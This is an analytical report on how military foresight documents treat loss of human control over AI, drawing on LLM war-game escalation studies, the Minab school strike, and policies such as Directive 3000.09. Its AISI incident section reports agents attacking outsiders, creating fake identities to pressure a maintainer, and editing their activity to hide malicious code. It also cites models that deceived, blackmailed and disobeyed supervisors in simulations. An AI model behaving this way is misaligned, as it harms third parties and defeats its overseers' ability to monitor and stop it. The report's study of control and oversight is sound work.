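Congress ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, so the subject should reach officials who can change budgets and requirements.

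The committee must study AI more advanced than today's, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It has to examine technologies that might lead to such systems, such as frontier models and AI agents, and compare American progress with that of adversaries. It must also consider how these systems would affect military operations and propose how the department should adopt and govern them, including how people would oversee and override them. This instruction to consider whether people could still stop an advanced system is unusually direct among American documents on future war.

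The law required the committee to be established by 1 April 2026 and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report was therefore not yet due at the beginning of December 2026. The committee is due to end on 31 December 2027. The order is evidence that Congress considers AGI worth planning for, but it is not a finding that AGI is near or that people would lose control of it.

Under the 30-day target, the department could field every major model released during 2026 before Congress receives any advice on overriding more advanced ones. Some of that experience would help the committee by showing how officers treat AI advice and which safeguards they switch off. But an override is hard to add once a system is in use. If the agent that steers a patrol boat also controls its only radio receiver, a rule that the operator must be able to recall the boat will not help until someone installs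 a second receiver that the agent cannot control.

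## What experiments and events since 2024 show

In the main crisis simulations since 2024, language models have tended to escalate, and they often give different advice when asked the same question twice. This supports the foresight reports' warnings about AI and escalation, although nobody has shown that a model in a real command system would behave as it does in a simulation. Events are harder to interpret. AI's part in a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 remains in dispute because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In July 2026, AI agents that a British government institute was testing took harmful action against real people online without being told to. The institute stopped them within an hour of noticing.

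### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 days. Some of the countries had conflicting aims. Each day a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three settings (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that the crisis was simulated.

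Every action had a score: −2 for de-escalation such as opening peace talks, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country that opened thirty rounds of peace talks and launched one nuclear attack would score zero overall, so the averages make sense only alongside the counts of violent actions.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and it launched 1.2 nuclear attacks per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any setting. Most of the increases between the start and end of a run were not statistically significant, so the evidence for steady escalation is weaker than the evidence for sudden jumps, which appeared in many runs. The most violent model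 was GPT-4-Base, which lacks GPT-4's later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. Armies are unlikely to use such a model, but the gap suggests that training accounts for much of the other models' restraint, and people can sometimes undo that training.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models playing separately. This allows a check on whether people do better than the models, which a game without human players cannot provide. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI weapon. In the second half, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

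The models' choices broadly resembled the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. In the first half of the game, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A staff officer who used such a model to rehearse an argument among advisers would probably hear too little disagreement.

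The experiment varied whether the teams of experts read that the AI weapon was accurate and whether they had a well-trained crew. Neither difference measurably affected what the experts recommended. With only about twelve teams for each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little support to the idea that experienced people will automatically control a less reliable machine more tightly.

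### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further.

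| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, and in only one of them did a model, Gemini, deliberately choose all-out war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's accident rule then raised to all-out war. Payne gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15% chance of ending up one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder than the player intended, to imitate technical faults, garbled messages and unauthorised attacks. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

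This is accidental escalation, but the accidents could lead to all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already deliberately escalated to near that level. Similarly, a software fault on the patrol boats in the strait is much more dangerous when a commander has just ordered them to close in on the frigate and prepare to fire than when they are two miles away with their guns locked.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly. The rules partly explain this, because the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some models also read that their opportunity might not come again. Models may therefore have escalated simply because they understood that the game rewarded it.

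Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it seem far more restrained than it was under a deadline, and military crises often involve ultimatums.

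Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They wrote 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and put them to eight American and Chinese models. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Threats were far more common, and threats and use together made up between 8% of answers (for ERNIE) and 23% (for GLM), both Chinese models.

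The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's figure is still about twice as high, probably partly because of the rewards for escalating. A small risk per answer can therefore become a large one if officers consult a model every hour through a long crisis.

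### Whether a game predicts a command system

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict these models are premature. Elbaum and Panter repeated the version of Rivera's game that starts without a conflict, using a small model with little safety training, and tested two changes that require no technical skill. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%.

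This is good evidence that users can reduce escalation with little effort, at least in one model and one game. It is also evidence that the result changes easily. The extra instruction was under 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, and a hurried officer who asked for "decisive options" might increase escalation instead. Jensen and colleagues tested a similar change by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered everything would have scored well.

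None of these teams tested a command system. In a real headquarters, a model would work from intelligence reports, maps and rules of engagement, and a contractor would have adapted it to the job. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version and needs separate tests. Developers also replace models quickly, and by December 2026 they had released newer ones than any in these studies.

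The simulations also do not test how commanders use a model's advice. Lamparth's experts and models played separate games, and no human made decisions in the other studies. Rivera and colleagues worry that officers who are short of time will carry out a model's proposals with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. Testing for this automation bias would require officers to make decisions with advice from a model, some of it bad. Escalation scores also do not show whom an attack kills. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds measures of legal and moral risk to Rivera's method, and these measures would be useful for judging targeting software.

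The games are therefore weak evidence of how often a military system would recommend an attack. They are better evidence that a good result in one test may not carry over to the next, because changing the model, the deadline, the rules or a few sentences of instructions changed the outcome.

### How far a model's advice varies

Several foresight reports warn that AI systems may behave in unexpected ways, but they do not quantify this. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tried to do so in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They had five models advise the president in their own words during a version of the Taiwan Strait crisis. Software compared the meaning of each pair of answers and scored the difference from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In trials, replacing words with synonyms produced an average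 score of 0.08, while changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37. The team treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

When the team asked the same question repeatedly at the default setting for randomness, all five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one answer, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. In another, it advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons when Chinese boats threatened them. That pair scored 0.73. Answers varied less when the team described a specific incident and asked how to respond, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond.

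An obvious remedy is to turn the randomness down. The team set it to zero and worded the question in 20 ways that meant the same thing. The advice still varied, but much less than it had for identical questions at the default setting. For most of the models, rewording had about the same effect as a small amount of randomness, so the paper's abstract somewhat overstates the effect of rewording. Still, two officers who describe the same collision in different words could get different advice from software that always gives the same answer to the same text.

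Jensen and colleagues found similar instability in multiple-choice answers in 2026. They asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options between repeats. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would have no warning that the model's advice was unstable.

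However, a consistent model is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. It is also unclear how these figures compare with those for people, because neither team measured how often human advisers would change their minds when asked the same question five times.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and attributed the strike to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon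 release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (July 2026) described pressure from Congress to publish the results. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent checking a particular target, including the school, because several teams can work at once and staff can prepare targets weeks before a war.

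The cause of the strike is in dispute. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry, reported that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays these findings but names only AI in its headline. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

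These accounts could all be accurate. If someone gave Maven an old record that listed the site as military, the software could have worked as Palantir designed it to and still recommended a school as a target. Outdated information can also cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed faulty maps and databases. To show that AI made the difference in Minab, investigators would need to establish that officers checked less because the recommendation came from Maven, or that the system's speed left them too little time to check.

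Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly ran within Maven at the time, said in June that humans make such decisions, but that he did not know what part Claude had played in this one, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Even if both are right, the question of supervision remains open, because the overloaded operator with thirty patrol boats also made the final decision. Supervision depends on whether the officer in charge could see how old the information was, had newer images to compare it with, and had time to ask for them.

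Commentators drew conclusions long before this evidence was available. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That view may prove correct, but it could only have been an inference then from how such systems generally work. If Maven kept a record of its reasons, as the Defense Science Board recommended for autonomous systems in 2016, the Pentagon could probably settle much of the dispute by publishing it.

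The foresight reports would have given a planner only partial warning of a case like the one in Minab. On over-reliance on AI, they mostly warn that it could start or widen a war, but in Minab the war had already begun, and the victims were civilians. The 2018 British edition came closest, warning that badly designed and poorly supervised machines might cause unjustifiable deaths.

### AI agents that acted outside a test

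The foresight reports mostly treat loss of control to the system as a distant possibility or a fear that others hold, but there is now some evidence on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in simulated high-stakes decisions. Models deceived without being told to and launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. But like the other simulations, this one involved no real weapons or victims.

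During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times in total across seven models. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI counted 19 actions against outsiders, spread over ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

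In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI gives several explanations for the agents' misbehaviour. The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could not complete it without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had also not explicitly told them not to deceive people or attack outside targets, because it assumed that their training made this unnecessary.

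The incident is only a partial example of losing control to a system. The agents pursued the goal AISI had set, though by means it had not intended. They did not try to break into AISI's other systems, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and nobody had noticed because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. This was clearly a loss of supervision, and the agent's attempt to hide its activity shows how such a loss could become harder to correct.

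In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up published in October 2026, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked it separately. A navy therefore could not rely on interviewing a model to predict what it would do on a mission. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often described the scenario as a test, so they may have become safer or better at recognising tests.

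Armed forces have reasons to recreate some of AISI's conditions. A military hacking unit would probably want a model that has no filters against cyberattacks, connects to outside networks and works on difficult targets. The US strategy of January 2026 also calls for AI agents to help manage battles. If an agent on a government computer attacked a foreign ministry's software without orders, the ministry might well treat the attack as deliberate. The reports barely consider this route to accidental escalation.

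Still, the incident does not show that a military agent would disobey its commander. It involved a small number of runs under unusual conditions. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Nobody tested the most important case for a weapon, in which an operator orders an agent to stop and the agent has a reason to continue. A navy could test this before deployment by ordering an agent, many times and under different pressures, to abandon a nearly finished mission.

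### Talks between the United States and China

NATO's 2025 report expressed doubt that existing crisis communication could cope with the risks from AI. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced that the two countries would have a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

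Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

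This is more than some of the reports predicted. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council thought countries would struggle to agree on limits for AI, and in 2026 the British defence ministry listed agreed norms for new technology among its unlikely events. But Bessent's wording would permit an officer to approve a target every few seconds, or to start a mission and learn the results that evening, because in both cases the officer is involved in the decision. To protect human control, an agreement would have to specify what the officer must know and be able to stop.

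The incident channel could help after accidents like those in Payne's games, which the other side could not recognise as accidents. A government could explain by phone, but the other government would have to believe it. Some of Payne's models planned to use their own accidents as cover for deliberate escalation, and a human leader could do the same. Records from the weapon would make an explanation more convincing, though few armed forces would want to show a rival how their software works.

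The channel also works only if someone answers, and a new line does not remove the political motive Bresnick saw behind China's silence in earlier crises.

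## Why the reports say little about losing control

The best-supported explanation for the reports' thin coverage of losing control is that officials write them for people who plan forces and budgets, and so present AI mainly as an advantage to win. Four other explanations are plausible: policy documents may already cover control, the reports may take too long to write, too many people may have to agree on a public text, or the writers may have found the evidence too thin. Each accounts for part of the pattern. But it was possible to raise the subject early and in public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), a public document released more than five months before ChatGPT, commits the ministry to considering "extreme and even existential risks" from AI.

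### What the policies on military AI require

A foresight team could reasonably leave control out if policy already dealt with it. Three policies matter most for the countries and alliance behind these reports.

In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, which NATO still treats as current: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Under governability, the principle closest to controllability, NATO and its members commit to AI that allows "appropriate human-machine interaction" and that people can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not define "appropriate" or set any tests. NATO later set up a review board to help members apply the principles (NATO, 2022).

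The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is much more detailed. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The directive also sets out how such a weapon can be approved. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before forces use it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that shoot at incoming missiles or drones too fast or numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from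 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the policy with the widest practical reach. It applies to software that proposes courses of action to commanders, and even to LLMs in personnel work. Teams must state the conditions they designed a system for, show that it behaves safely outside them, and consider failures that could spread between connected systems. The ministry describes the policy as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished, but by 2025 it was calling the policy its principal framework for adopting AI responsibly.

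| | NATO principles | US directive | UK policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | All types of AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Nearly all defence AI |
| Leaves out | Nothing stated | Cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, software that is not a weapon | Search engines, low-risk office tools |
| Human role | Clear human responsibility | Appropriate human judgement over force | Meaningful human control |
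| Stopping a system | People can disengage or deactivate it | Operators have clear procedures to deactivate it | Staff withdraw it until a review |
| A system that resists being stopped | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Whether policy fills the gap

The policies deal fairly well with malfunction. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for instructions. That rule would help when false navigation signals steer an armed patrol boat towards a frigate, provided the boat's software could detect that something was wrong.

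The three policies also address lost supervision, though less precisely. The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to include unusual situations that force people back to older ways of working, and it warns that convincing but wrong output from generative AI could mislead operators. None of the policies limits how many machines one person may supervise, which was the problem for the operator with thirty boats.

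All three policies cover loss of control to the system only by implication. They are written as if a clear procedure were enough to switch a system off. A strict American reviewer could reject a patrol boat whose AI agent is able to disable the boat's only receiver, because the operator's procedure would be useless if the agent did so. But a reviewer who tested the recall order when the agent had no reason to resist would see the boat turn for home and might well approve it. The directive does require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and they could catch the problem if they thought to give the agent a reason to disobey.

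The directive's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. It excludes cyber tools and software that is not itself a weapon, so it would not have covered the agents that acted against outsiders in the British test of July 2026, and it would not cover an agent that plans a campaign for human commanders. The Pentagon's general ethical principles do apply to such systems and call for a way to deactivate them, but they do not require the same senior review.

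The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also discusses treating a whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring more software under the directive. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warned that people were confusing several kinds of autonomous weapon with one another and with "agentic warfare".

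Foresight teams do not seem to be leaving control to the policy staff on purpose. If they were, they would probably direct readers to the policies. NATO's 2025 trends report does mention the alliance's principles, but in its chapter on public trust. The policy staff, meanwhile, expected help from foresight. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called safety concerns about emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use" and said that preparing for AI would take strategic foresight, including alternative scenarios. The strategy did not ask for a scenario about losing control, and the surrounding paragraphs are mostly about hostile use of AI. Still, the trends report published nine months later has no such scenario, so each document leaves part of the work to the other.

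The division between foresight and policy was never strict. In 2018 the British foresight team included human approval of lethal force in its executive summary. Policymakers also borrow from foresight reports. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the definition of autonomy from NATO's 2020 trends report, which does not specify whether anyone can step in. The ministry added its own requirements for control, but a less careful organisation might have used the definition without adding any.

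### Readers who plan forces

Officials who decide what to buy want to know what AI will do for the force. Reports for these officials are therefore likely to discuss a failure of control mainly when it would reduce performance, while publishers that buy no weapons are likely to give more space to the wider dangers. The documents broadly fit this pattern. NATO's scientists worried in 2023 that unreliable AI would bring on another AI winter and deprive the alliance of AI's benefits. The National Intelligence Council, which buys no weapons, imagined AI advisers contributing to a nuclear war and listed runaway AI as an existential risk.

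The two outside studies fit this explanation too. RAND Europe worked partly for the Foreign Office and named escalation and AGI among its priorities. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had asked for policy advice, explained how autonomous weapons could widen a crisis. Both had to say what a government should do about danger, whereas a trends report can stop after describing the technology. But both were also more independent than serving officials, and either difference could explain why they wrote more frankly.

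NATO's 2025 report allows a closer comparison, since its chapters on synthetic biology and AI had the same publisher, readers and date. The biology chapter calls the risks of harmful use "enormous" and recommends safeguards. Nearly all the planners reading it expect to order AI, but none expects to order a biological weapon, because NATO's members have renounced them by treaty. Better evidence about dangerous pathogens may also explain some of the contrast.

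Foresight reports are meant to help armed forces gain an advantage, which explains their emphasis but is a poor reason to leave out control. A separate recall channel, a test range and enough operators to watch thirty uncrewed boats all cost money and have to be planned years ahead, so they belong in reports about future forces. Even the Defense Science Board, which wanted faster adoption, gave practical advice on correcting and stopping machines.

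### Old evidence in new reports

The gap between research and publication varies widely. NATO's 2023 team gathered most of its evidence before ChatGPT appeared and published a few months after it, while the British team worked on the 2024 edition for more than four years.

Delay is therefore a good explanation for the near absence of LLMs from NATO's 2023 report, and it may also account for some of what the British edition lacks. It cannot explain why NATO's 2025 report contains less about control than the 2023 report. The 2025 report drew on workshops held in 2024 and cited a news story from that June, so if old evidence were the main obstacle, it should have covered control more fully. Such studies can also be done quickly, as RAND Europe completed its own in a month.

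Much of the relevant reasoning did not depend on LLMs. The National Security Commission made its argument about escalation in March 2021. In its 2022 strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that reducing human involvement in operations, or even human control over them, could "create spirals of violence and escalation". It expected some systems to malfunction, particularly if armed forces lowered safety standards in a rush to use them. It also expected some to behave unpredictably because of how they interacted. The ministry wanted to learn from industries such as finance that have protocols to limit sudden shocks.

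That last idea is the obvious remedy for a military version of the Flash Crash, which the ministry's foresight team described in 2018. The team could have discussed it in the 2024 edition without new research. Instead, that edition's executive summary gives a general warning that new technology might increase miscalculation.

### Many contributors and a public text

Large groups tend to settle on wording that nobody objects to, and officials may keep their worst fears out of a public document. The reports show signs of this caution. The British report of 2018 attributes the fear of a rogue AI to unnamed people, and NATO's report of 2025 attributes doubts about crisis communication to "experts". NATO also classified its report's second volume, which may be blunter.

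The difficulty of getting countries to agree does not seem to be the main reason the reports say little about losing control. NATO's allies jointly committed themselves to the principle that people must be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, yet NATO's trends reports are vaguer, even though they do not speak for the alliance and so needed no such agreement. The countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 also agreed to warn publicly of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", according to a House of Lords Library briefing prepared for a debate in January 2026. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation too, since the briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, speaking publicly in October 2025 of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

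Who contributes to a report may matter more than how many people do. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues say they commented on draft sections of the ministry's 2022 strategy. They worked at three research centres concerned with extreme risks and AI governance, and they say the strategy's commitment to consider existential risks reflects their recommendations. Advisers may overrate their own influence, and the ministry could have included the commitment anyway. But their involvement would help explain why a strategy meant to speed up the use of AI went further on extreme risks than most of the foresight reports did.

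The ministry's 2026 paper thanks only government, military and alliance bodies, though its list is incomplete. Finding out whether anyone proposed a passage on losing control and, if so, who removed it would require the drafts and the comments on them.

### Evidence that seemed too thin

The authors may have judged that nobody knew enough about losing control to say much. A good report would then raise the danger and explain why it deserved little space. The National Intelligence Council did roughly this in 2021, when it called runaway AI and similar threats improbable and hard to forecast. Most of the other teams gave no reasons, so readers cannot tell a considered judgement from an oversight.

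It was defensible for the earlier editions to say little about losing control to the system itself, because the argument for that risk was largely theoretical and the AI of the time could not carry out long tasks alone. Even in January 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts considered AI incapable of undermining human control and disagreed about when it would become a serious risk, if ever. But the same briefing describes an experiment in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials and disobeyed commands in an imaginary company. That result was public before the British paper of March 2026. The institute's incident with real targets came four months after the paper, too late for it to cover.

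The briefing also distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI works against its overseers, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Passive loss is close to what this report calls loss of supervision, and there has long been solid evidence for it. In 2016 the Defense Science Board described people's difficulty in suddenly taking over from automation as "well documented".

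The reports also apply different standards to benefits and dangers. The British paper of 2026 accepts that superintelligence is feasible by 2040, although the evidence for this is at least as uncertain as the evidence for losing control, and then focuses on which side will have it. A report that treats such a system as credible enough to plan for should also ask whether its owners could stop it.

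### Technology as an outside force

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, which faulted NATO's 2025 report for its opaque methods, also accuses the report of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The article argues that innovation and institutions shape each other. It says NATO's team overlooked the specialist training that quantum computing needs, and how public trust and civilian data law can affect whether allies may use an AI system across borders. It also criticises the report for neglecting abrupt changes such as the arrival of superintelligence.

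This criticism matters for control because if AI is an outside force, planners can only prepare for a faster battlefield. But if institutions shape AI, people decided how many boats each operator would watch and how long the testers would have, and those decisions could be changed. NATO claims that rapid AI integration could transform conflict prevention, but doesn't say who is integrating it.

The article overstates its case, however. Its notes give the wrong year for the report, and it quotes little of the text. The report's key judgements on AI concern data infrastructure, competition for talent and cooperation between countries, all of which depend on institutions. NATO's scientists could reply that a technology study has to start from technology, and that the alliance has a separate foresight series on politics and security. The article concedes that a military alliance will naturally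 put defence uses first, and that limited time may have restricted the methods.

This answers the general charge well, but not the narrower charge that the institutions in the AI chapter are those that help NATO win a race. The chapter hardly mentions the institutions that test weapons, refuse to approve them or recall them.

### The case for saying little

Some would defend the reports for saying little about losing control, because senior readers have little time and a vivid page on rogue AI could distract them from likelier problems such as jammed radios and poor data. RAND Europe's team made a related complaint that AGI and autonomous weapons crowd out other subjects in public debate. Planners also cannot easily set a budget for a danger whose probability nobody knows, and readers may distrust the rest of a report if it sounds like science fiction.

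These are good reasons to treat the subject briefly. The head of MI5 covered it in a few sentences, saying that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The British paper of 2026 includes a list of unlikely events with grave consequences, and loss of control would fit there. Part of the danger is no longer speculative, since a navy can already test whether an AI agent obeys an order to abandon its mission.

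The other defence is that slow adoption is itself a risk. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that those who adapt to AI will prosper and those who fail to "will fall behind". The Defense Science Board had earlier called for using autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists noted. This view is also official American policy. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to move faster. The argument has force, because a navy that waits for perfect software gains no experience of how software fails.

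Whittlestone and colleagues answer that deploying AI as quickly as possible does not always benefit defence, and that some uses call for "strategic patience" until the military can assure their safety. That dispute is about when to put a system into service. A report can describe how people might lose control of a weapon in 2040 without delaying anything in 2026, and doing so could save time later. Under the US directive, a substantial change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can send it through both senior reviews again. A navy that discovers in 2035 that its patrol boats do not respond to recall orders would have to fix the software, test it and possibly wait for both approvals while the boats stayed in port.
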